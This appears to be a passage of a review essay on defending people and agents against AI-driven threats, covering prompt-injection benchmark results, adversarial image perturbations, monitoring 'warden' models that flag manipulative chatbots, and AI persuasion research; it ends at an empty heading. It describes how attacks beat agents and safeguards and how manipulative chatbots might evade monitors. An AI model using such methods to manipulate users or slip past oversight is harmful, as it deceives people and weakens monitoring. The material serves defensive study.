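Attackers can practise on an AI agent in a way they can't on an accounts clerk, by running the same model themselves and trying thousands of attacks before sending one to a victim. Dziemian and colleagues found that attackers often don't need to know which model the victim uses if they have practised on a strong one. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

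Failed attacks may not alert the victim either. *INFUSE*, a set of indirect prompt injection tests from October 2026, found that attacks compromised agents in 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, and in 15.4% under a simpler automatic check. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs, so *INFUSE* suggests that agents mostly resist by carrying on with the task. Unless the agent mentions the attack, the user doesn't learn that anyone tried, and the attacker can try again.

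Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious, because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack, and people in the competition worked hard on every attack. An agent that read 1,000 web pages a day would come across about three injections a year at the frequency Khodayari and colleagues found, and most of them would not be aimed at its user. The argument is stronger when an attacker can send material directly to the victim's agent, for example by email.

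### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has held further competitions and turned the best attacks into a benchmark. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's arena among its outside tests, along with a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The most detailed results come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its tests of new models.

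In July 2026, Anthropic reported results on 1,130 attacks from the first-quarter round, which had 28 new scenarios. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of beating Claude Opus 5 on the first attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attackers beat Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, 16.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20% of the time. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) responded that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

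The next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, used a larger version of the benchmark, with more scenarios and 1,804 attacks from the first two quarters. Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, more than twice as high as in July. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave on its safety filters, which passed some requests for Opus 5 to an older model, as they would in normal use. Because of these changes, scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable.

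These results also can't show whether it has become harder for attackers to hide an attack from the user. Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model to follow a planted instruction, but doesn't separately report how often the user would have noticed.

The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan recently made Shade much stronger. In the coding tests in the table, Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

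| Test (all with extended reasoning) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, first attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Older Shade, coding, share of attempts | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Stronger Shade, coding, share of attempts | 56.9% | 90.9% |
| Stronger Shade, with an added safeguard | 12.8% | 18.2% |

The stronger Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic then used to test the models, a large advantage that real attackers rarely have. So the 91% figure doesn't predict how Opus 5 would fare in ordinary use. But a model can evidently resist nearly all of one set of attacks and still fall to most of another.

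In the coding tests, every successful attack that the stronger Shade aimed at Fable 5.1 beat an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Anthropic's software passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they appear to involve dangerous hacking skills, and it did so with about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. These results show that a safeguard against one danger can increase another, but they don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the software may have passed on the requests that were easiest to exploit.

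Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models tested, so a model that resists hidden instructions isn't necessarily cautious in general.

A hijacked agent can leave the harmful action out of its response, but it still has to carry it out. Developers can have a second AI inspect each action before it takes effect, so they don't have to rely on the model or the user noticing. Anthropic's products can combine this check with one on what the agent reads.

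Anthropic found that with both checks on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each. Without the checks, 2.6% of attempts succeeded. Because only 110 scenarios were tested, the true share of scenarios open to attack could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Professional attackers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and hadn't adapted them to the two checks, so the result doesn't show how well the checks would work against an attacker who had studied them.

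## Images altered so that both people and classifiers err

An attacker who plants instructions for an AI agent doesn't need the user to read them. Similarly, adversarial perturbations can change the image a machine receives while being too small for a person to see. If a fraudster could alter the logo on a fake invoice this way, the change might stop a filter from recognising the logo without making the invoice look any less convincing to the accounts clerk.

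Images also allow a cleaner experiment than emails or web pages, because researchers can show the same altered picture to people and classifiers and see whether both make the same mistakes.

### Why most perturbations don't affect people

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, that set the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. To make an adversarial perturbation, software calculates how a small change in each number would affect the classifier's output, then changes the numbers together to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Researchers cap the change to each number with a limit called ε (epsilon), so at ε = 8 no number may change by more than 8. A medium-sized picture contains about 150,000 of these numbers, so tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the classifier.

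People don't respond to adversarial perturbations partly for physical reasons. Zhou and Firestone (2018) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that the eye is less sensitive than a computer to fine detail and contrast, and that some perturbations are too small for a monitor to display. A person's failure to respond to such perturbations tells us little about how people recognise objects.

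Classifiers also accept a huge range of images that people would reject. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected images that a network confidently put in a category such as "cat" and estimated in how many independent directions they varied. Real photographs of one category, each made up of 3,072 numbers, varied in about ten directions, while the images that an ordinary network accepted varied in about 3,060. Because the accepted images spread through nearly the whole space of possible pictures, almost any photograph of a dog is a short distance from something the network accepts as a cat. Most of what the network accepts looks like static to a person. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, also accepted a huge range of images, about as wide for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of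 a bedroom".

There is no reason to expect a perturbation to influence people if it exploits something only the classifier responds to. If an altered picture pushes people towards the same wrong answer as the classifier, the change probably involves something both use to recognise objects.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make images that both people and classifiers would get wrong. They couldn't calculate how a change would affect a human brain, but a perturbation that fools many classifiers often fools others that it wasn't designed for, so they built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once. They gave some of these networks an initial layer that blurred the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the perturbation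 would depend less on detail that a person would miss. They limited the perturbation to ε = 32, which was large enough for people to notice but, in their judgment, too small to change what the picture actually showed.

The 38 participants had to choose between two answers for each picture, such as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed in quick succession to cut short the brain's processing of the picture.

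People might do worse on altered pictures just because any disturbance makes a picture harder to see. To check this, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped version is an equally large disturbance but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the original perturbations fooled those networks in 57% to 89% of cases.

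People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Counting each participant once for each pair of categories they saw, accuracy was lower with the originals in 61 of 91 cases, when chance alone would give about 45. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. It puts the increase in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points, so a perturbation that fooled a network more often than not caused people to make about one extra mistake in every 15 pictures.

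Another test gave participants no correct option. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of categories, they chose the intended answer more often than chance. Poor picture quality can't easily explain this, since a blurred aeroplane looks no more like a dog than a cat.

The time limit made these effects easier to detect, because people in a hurry make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a small influence shows up as a change in their error rate. A brief glimpse also gives the brain little chance to use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the altered pictures. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell whether a longer look makes people robust or whether perturbations better suited to longer viewing would still fool them. A clerk can look at an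 invoice for as long as needed, so the experiment is better evidence about how vision works than about the danger to office workers.

In a later test with cats and dogs and no time limit, people made mistakes on 13.5% of pictures with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original perturbations may simply have covered parts of the picture that people needed. The flipped control can't rule this out because it covers different parts.

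### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone took pictures that other researchers had made to fool classifiers, without regard to human vision. They told participants that a machine had given the pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess those labels. One set had 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as things like a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants who were offered the machine's label and a random one chose the machine's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

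The 88% is less impressive than it sounds. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that a participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as beating chance. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for random guessing. In the paper's own experiment, participants chose among four labels for each of ten patterns. When the wrong labels were random, participants matched the machine about 50% of the time. When the wrong labels suited the pattern's colours or shapes, as an orange curve might suggest a lighter or a table lamp as readily as a volcano, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

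Even if participants guessed every one of the machine's labels, that wouldn't mean the pictures had fooled them. Somebody can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, a distinction Zhou and Firestone draw themselves. A classifier has to choose the best label on its list, however poor the match. In another of their experiments, people could still read the altered handwritten digits correctly, so participants had to say which other digit the machine had chosen. Similarly, a clerk might work out why a filter had accepted a fake invoice without believing the invoice was real.

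Partial understanding can still help a defender. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) played people distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition system could process but earlier listeners couldn't transcribe. Participants could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards. Lepori and Firestone suggest that someone who realises a hidden command has just played could switch off the device without knowing what the command was.

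### Effects that survive a longer look

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and left both on the screen until they chose one. In one experiment, the pair might be an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and the researchers asked which looked more like a cat. Neither image looked like a cat, so any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations.

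At ε = 2, people chose the version altered towards the named category 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The 389 participants' preference was too consistent to be due to chance, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

But this was a slight bias in a forced comparison. When people were asked what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even at ε = 16. A shift of two percentage points means 20 more choices in every 1,000, which could matter to someone trying to influence a very large audience, but a fraudster would probably gain more from a better-written email.

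Pictures made with robust networks, which are trained to resist perturbations, affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of animals. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no random patterns afterwards, and asked them to pick one of nine categories. With the strongest changes in their main results, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the changes were designed to suggest a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Equally large changes designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people.

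The effect changed little as viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse. However, most people would look at an invoice for longer than 800 milliseconds.

The strongest of these perturbations, if spread evenly, would change every pixel value by about 20 on the 255-point scale. Random changes of that size don't stop people recognising an animal, but the changes made using the robust networks formed features that people associate with a different animal. It is debatable whether such a picture fools people or has become a picture of something else.

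### What robust training does for the defender

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which software attacks the network throughout its training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The inner part searches for the perturbation within the limit that maximizes the network's error, $L$. The outer part adjusts the network's settings, $\theta$, to reduce that error on average. This discourages reliance on faint patterns that a small change can reverse. The network probably then depends more on features that people also use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it, and people can see the changes.

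A classifier that errs only when people also err helps the defender if the attacker needs people to go on seeing the original content. For example, someone who streams a pirated boxing match must get it past a copyright detector while keeping it watchable. A change that viewers couldn't see would do both. But if the detector fails only when the boxers no longer look like boxers, evading it would ruin the stream for viewers.

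A forger benefits from a change that misleads the AI filter and the human clerk in the same way. Changes that fool a robust classifier are more likely to do that.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked 10,000 small photographs at ε = 8. Their classifier, then the most robust for that collection, labelled 73.7% correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the classifier.

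| Altered pictures that fooled the classifier | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still recognisable as the original object | 1,902 | 72% |
| No longer clearly showed any object | about 443 | 17% |
| Misled most of the people in the same way as the classifier | about 284 | 11% |

Someone like the pirate needs to be understood, so they could use only the 1,902 pictures that were still recognisable. This cuts the attack's success rate from 26% to 19%. That helps the defender, but the training helped far more. An ordinary classifier tested by Salvatore and colleagues got none of the pictures right under the same kind of attack.

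Of the 10,000 pictures, 284 (2.8%) misled both the people and the classifier, which is the figure that matters to a forger. The attack wasn't designed to mislead people, so a forger who tried to might do better. The estimate is rough because the pictures were only 32 pixels wide and the people were three of the researchers.

These shared errors also limit what better training can achieve. If a perturbation turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of something else, a classifier that judges by appearance should not be expected to label it "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label about 90% of the 10,000 altered pictures, assuming they correctly labelled every picture that the classifier did. They project that accuracy will level off at about the same figure as classifiers get larger.

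*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives an informal example of the same limit. Attacks at ε = 8 changed one classifier's answers from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience that saw the two altered pictures and a short list of labels mostly made the same mistakes, though two selected pictures can't show how common such errors are.

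Fort also found that an earlier attack, which had apparently defeated this defence almost completely, had accidentally exceeded the limit by up to 20 times, and people could plainly see the changes. When an attacker needs to preserve what people see, a success rate is meaningful only if somebody has checked the altered pictures.

### Where people and robust classifiers still differ

Robust training doesn't make classifiers judge every picture as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) started with four robust classifiers. They used an image generator, rather than small changes to photographs, to search for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently put in different categories. They then asked 60 people, with no time limit, which of the two categories fitted each picture. Ten people judged each of the 1,008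 pictures.

| Compared with one person's answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures designed to divide them | 49% to 51% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 67% on average |
| Another person | 81% on average |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85% to 87% |

The first row is less bad than it looks. For each picture, people had to choose between two classifiers' answers, so the four classifiers were bound to average 50%. It is more informative that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, even on pictures about which all ten people agreed.

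The 17 other classifiers are better evidence, because the researchers didn't use them to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with people noticeably less than people agreed with one another. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the researchers had selected pictures on which classifiers disagreed. The more robust of the 17 didn't agree with people any more than the rest did, although a comparison of so few classifiers could miss a moderate link.

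Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training covers only small changes to real photographs and doesn't directly teach a classifier how to handle other pictures. But a fraudster can use an image generator to produce a new picture, just as they can use a language model to rewrite a whole email. Some pictures that people easily recognise will still mislead a robust classifier.

Salvatore and colleagues also found that, across 18 classifiers, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images. But the images that the most robust ones accepted still varied in about 250 directions, compared with about ten for real photographs. People could recognise samples from only a few categories, such as horse, dog and deer.

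A visible change doesn't always deter people, as the altered web pages showed. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people viewed photographs overlaid with geometric patterns of a kind that fooled some classifiers, and they still named the object correctly more than 93% of the time. The ten categories were easy to tell apart, but the result shows that an attacker can sometimes change an image obviously and leave its content recognizable to people.

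Some guardians that inspect screenshots use vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words. These models are still vulnerable to changes that people don't notice. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) describes research in which such changes led the models to produce harmful or incorrect output. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) concerns changes of at most ε = 4 that replace a model's answer with one the attacker chose. People barely respond to changes of that size, so the altered image would work almost as well on the human target, and the legibility requirement would do little to help the defender.

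Making large models robust could take a great deal of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on the small photographs they used would take existing methods about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They expected that progress would have to come from better methods rather than more computing power.

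### From picture labels to persuasion

None of these experiments tested whether an altered picture could persuade anyone to do anything. Participants mostly chose between labels for animals and everyday objects, with no penalty for wrong answers. Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both suggest that a perturbation could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but neither team tested this.

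Fraud also usually depends on a different kind of mistake. A participant who labels an altered picture of a dog as a bird is wrong about what it shows. A clerk who types a password into a copied login page may see everything on the page correctly, including Microsoft's logo, and be wrong only about who made it. The image experiments are therefore most relevant to guardians that must recognise a logo or an object, and less relevant to those that check a web address or an account number.

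## A second AI that warns people about a manipulative chatbot

A manipulative chatbot doesn't just mislead people about what they see, as altered pictures do, but tries to talk them into a decision and can answer their objections. Suppose the accounts clerk asks a chatbot to help choose a payment service for the firm, and the chatbot's owner secretly earns a commission on the most expensive one. A guardian could read the conversation and warn the clerk, so this is another case of the guarded-person arrangement.

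Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a guardian of this kind, which they call a warden: a language model that reads the conversation but not the chatbot's private reasoning. After each chatbot message, the warden either sends the person a private note or stays silent. It can't block or change the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot never receives the notes.

### Four decisions, with and without a warden

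The 120 participants, recruited online, each made four decisions while talking to a chatbot. They chose between two job candidates, decided how much access to their computer to give an AI that was building a website, picked a bold or a safe strategy to present to a company's board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the chatbot honestly helped with the task. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, gaining access to all the user's personal files, or selling the fund that paid the broker a high fee. Wachowiak and colleagues mixed the two kinds of conversation so that participants would be less likely to assume the chatbot was manipulating them.

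One group of participants had a warden and the other didn't. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, including that the warden would reduce the manipulative chatbot's success in every scenario. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In 65.4% of cases without a warden, people made the decision the manipulative chatbot was steering them toward. With a warden, this fell to 30.4%. Some people would have chosen the weaker candidate or the worse fund without any manipulation, so the chatbot didn't cause all of these decisions. The 30.4% also includes people who received a warning and ignored it, so it isn't the warden's miss rate.

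| Decision | Fall in the manipulative chatbot's success | Effect of the warden when the chatbot was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points | Some people became too worried about the worst case |
| Access to files | 39 points | People shared less, but usually offered a narrower alternative |
| Board strategy | 38 points | More people chose the better strategy |
| Hiring | 19 points (not significant) | The warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' merits for steering |

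Each scenario had only about 30 manipulative conversations with a warden and 30 without, so the margin of error is roughly 25 points either way. The hiring result is therefore compatible with no effect or with an effect as large as in the other three scenarios.

Hiring could plausibly be harder, though, because the warden has no obvious right answer to check the chatbot's advice against. A website plainly doesn't need access to every personal file, and anyone can calculate which fund has the highest expected return. When two candidates have different strengths, the warden has to rely more on how the chatbot argues, but an honest adviser also raises doubts about a candidate.

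### When the warnings are worth the false alarms

When the chatbot was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. Whether the warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how many chatbots are manipulative.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the study, the warden prevents 35 bad decisions in those 100 and spoils about 77 good ones in the other 900. If both kinds of error cost the same, people would be better off without it. In general, the warden pays off only when the share of manipulative conversations is above

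$$m^* = \frac{c}{c + kg}$$

where $c$ is the loss in honest conversations (8.6 points), $g$ is the fall in the manipulative chatbot's success (35.0 points), and $k$ is how many times as much a successful manipulation costs as a good decision lost to a false alarm. With equal costs, the threshold is 8.6 ÷ 43.6, or about 20%. If a successful manipulation costs ten times as much, it falls to 8.6 ÷ 358.6, or 2.4%.

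In hiring, a false alarm can fairly be assumed to do as much harm as a successful manipulation, because the firm ends up with the weaker candidate either way. The warden also performed worst there. With a gain of only 19 points, the threshold for hiring would be at least 31%, since false alarms did more harm than average in that scenario. For access to files, a false alarm means spending a few minutes to find another way to share a document, while a successful manipulation exposes everything in the user's home folder. Treating the manipulation as ten or more times as harmful is easy to justify.

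The 20% figure is uncertain. It rests on about 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without, so the 8.6-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. If both kinds of harm count equally, the true threshold could be from zero to about 35%.

Manipulative conversations are probably much rarer than one in five. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviewed studies in which AI proved highly persuasive and found no evidence of similar effects in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reached a similar view but warned that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. Neither conclusion is an estimate of how many chatbots are manipulative. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, a warden that read them all would be worthwhile only if a successful manipulation did about 245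 times as much harm as a false alarm.

A firm could avoid most of this problem by using the warden selectively, for example when a chatbot earns a commission or asks for access to files. It could also choose a guardian that raises fewer false alarms. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared several guardians that screen users' requests to an AI. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 43% of harmless ones, while Granite Guardian missed 11% and wrongly flagged 8%. If missing a harmful request were as bad as flagging a harmless one, Llama Guard 3 would be the better choice only when more than 83% of requests were harmful.

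### Why a guardian weaker than the attacker can help

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model played the person. The simulations covered 14 scenarios and seven model families. Within each family, the strongest model played the manipulative chatbot and the weakest played the person.

| Warden | Manipulative chatbot's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
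| Weak (the same model as the simulated person) | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the chatbot) | 10.8% |

Adding even the weak warden helped far more than replacing it with a strong one. The weak warden was no more capable than the simulated person it protected, so its advantage must have come from its role. The person had to keep up a conversation with a more capable model and reach a decision, while the warden only had to look for signs of manipulation. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical, without a warden, worked nearly as well as a warden, although several wardens did better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from looking for manipulation at all.

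A warden can also help without winning the argument. It can point out that the chatbot has ignored a question or asked for more access than it needs, then let the person reconsider. Noticing pressure is probably easier than applying it well, just as a reader can spot a weak argument without being able to write a better one.

People may especially need this help with chatbots. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume an AI can't be persuaded, so they see little point in objecting. A warden can raise the objections they don't bother to make.

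The simulated people followed the warden's advice extremely closely, so the simulations are a poor guide to how much wardens would help real people. They are better evidence that a weak model can produce useful warnings. False alarms also did more damage in the simulations. Wardens reduced the honest chatbots' success by 14.8 points and the manipulative chatbots' by 22.3. If stopping an honest chatbot is as bad as letting a manipulative one succeed, wardens do more good than harm only when more than about 40% of chatbots are manipulative.

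### Whether the advice or the warden's presence protected people

The presence of a warden may itself make people more suspicious. To separate this effect from that of the warden's advice, the researchers would have needed a group whose warden gave warnings at random or said nothing useful.

The smaller effect on honest conversations doesn't by itself show that the content of the warnings mattered. Even if the warnings only made people distrust every chatbot, they would have hurt the manipulative chatbot more than the honest one, because a person who ignores an honest chatbot can still choose the stronger candidate by reading the two profiles.

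In the simulations, the manipulative chatbot's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only announce a risk. This is evidence that the content of a warning matters, but the simulated people follow almost all of the warden's advice. Wachowiak and colleagues leave open whether the content matters for human users.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. In its preregistered experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery or one-sided praise for a hotel, in ten of its 28 messages. In one group, when a separate AI detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and a message named the tactic and invited the person to reconsider. This group followed 53.7% of the manipulative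 suggestions, compared with 71.7% in a group with no warnings.

Two other groups were briefed about manipulative tactics before the conversation but received no warnings during it. They followed about 60% of the suggestions. With 30 people in each group, this was neither significantly better than no protection nor significantly worse than the live warnings. General alertness could therefore account for a good part of the benefit. The dog's warnings were also often wrong. About a third came at points where the script contained no manipulation, although the chatbot sometimes departed from its script.

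People who had to write a reply to each warning followed 63% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who got no warnings or people who could dismiss them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may use up the attention people need to judge the chatbot's message, but they didn't test this.

People could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never did. The live warnings didn't increase flagging, even though they changed decisions. A warning can evidently protect someone who couldn't say what was wrong with the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues caution that a monitor that changes people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation is itself a second persuader. They call for independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. In the warden study, participants rated their trust in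 the warden 3.9 out of 5 on average, so a biased warden could probably steer people too.

There is less evidence on scams that unfold over a conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. People tried the detector in one of the paper's two user studies, but the researchers treat that study as exploratory feedback, not a controlled test, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings would keep anyone from losing money.

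### A chatbot that tries to get past the warden

The most important open question from the warden study is what would happen if the chatbot adapted to the warden. The general instructions that Wachowiak and colleagues print for the manipulative chatbot are to persuade the other party and sound natural, and they don't mention a warden. The simulated people were told never to reveal the warden's advice. The 30.4% success rate therefore applies to a chatbot that had no reason to avoid detection. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

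A chatbot with information about the warden might apply less obvious pressure. The legibility claim predicts that it would then persuade fewer people. Nobody has tested this directly with a warden, but Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot designed to be subtle in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Participants in a pilot study had often seen through an earlier version, so the new one used at most one tactic in each reply and backed off when the person resisted.

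The researchers had 488 people ask this chatbot for advice and measured how far their beliefs moved towards its hidden goal on a 100-point scale. Without protection, beliefs moved by an average of 15.3 points. When the screen labelled the chatbot's tactics and explained its hidden motives, they moved by 3.3 points. The researchers had selected topics on which people's first ratings were low, and low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the 15.3-point shift. This tendency doesn't explain the 12-point difference between the groups.

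However, the labels for the tactics came from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, not from a guardian that had detected them. A real manipulator would not share its plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to get a language model to identify the tactics and motives from the conversation alone. They gave up on that approach because the model's agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

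This counts against the legibility claim, since manipulation too subtle for the model to detect still influenced people, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two annotators agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49, so the categories were hard to apply. A warden also only has to decide whether a conversation deserves a warning, which is easier than identifying a particular tactic and motive.

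The experiment is best read as an estimate of what an almost perfect guardian could achieve. It included no honest chatbot, so it can't measure the harm false alarms would do. Even with accurate labels, people didn't resist in about 40% of their messages, and those who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more. But people who were harder to persuade may have argued more, so this doesn't prove that arguing back protected anyone.

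### Persuasion that leaves little to flag

The best evidence of how persuasive AI has become comes from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy, and the experiments measured how far their partners' opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

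AI was also better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. Getting people to give money is closer to a fraudster's goal than changing their opinions, although giving away part of a bonus is a much smaller step than paying a false invoice.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The instructions printed in the warden study limited the manipulative chatbot to messages of two to four sentences, so the warden was not tested against the long, fact-heavy messages that worked best on people in these experiments.

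Such messages would give a guardian more to check. People are poor at spotting false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the techniques that make AI more persuasive also make it less accurate. A guardian that looked up each claim could catch errors the person would miss. Hackenburg and colleagues already used software to check claims against the web after the conversations.

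Fact-checking would not stop all harmful persuasion, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A chatbot could recommend the payment service that earns its owner a commission by giving only true facts in its favour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot's reasons would hold up if the user checked them, but the user would not know about the commission. The guardian would have to learn about the commission from outside the conversation, just as it would need outside information to detect a well-written phishing email.

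Knowing more about the person may not make the chatbot much more persuasive. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an AI with personal information about its debating partner was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. That figure compares AI with people, so it doesn't show how much the information helped. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some of their manipulative chatbots the user's personality scores and found no significant benefit. But their estimates ranged from a loss of 19 points in hiring to a gain of 20 in the board scenario, so they could have missed a sizeable effect.

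The effect of a single conversation also fades. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would limit a political campaign more than a fraudster, who only needs the clerk to stay persuaded until the payment goes through.

The tie with the coached debaters suggests that a platform could defend against manipulation without having to detect it, by limiting how much a chatbot writes and how quickly it replies. But this would bring a manipulative chatbot down only to the level of a very good human persuader, and it would make honest chatbots slower and less informative.

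## AI-written work checked by a person and by another AI

An AI can produce harmful work without having a hidden goal like the manipulative chatbot's. Suppose the accounts clerk asks an AI to write a program that pays approved invoices, and the program pays twice whenever a supplier sends the same invoice in two formats. The clerk reads the program, and a second AI reviews it. In this double-check arrangement, the fault costs the firm money only if both reviewers miss it.

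### Why readable work may not be checkable

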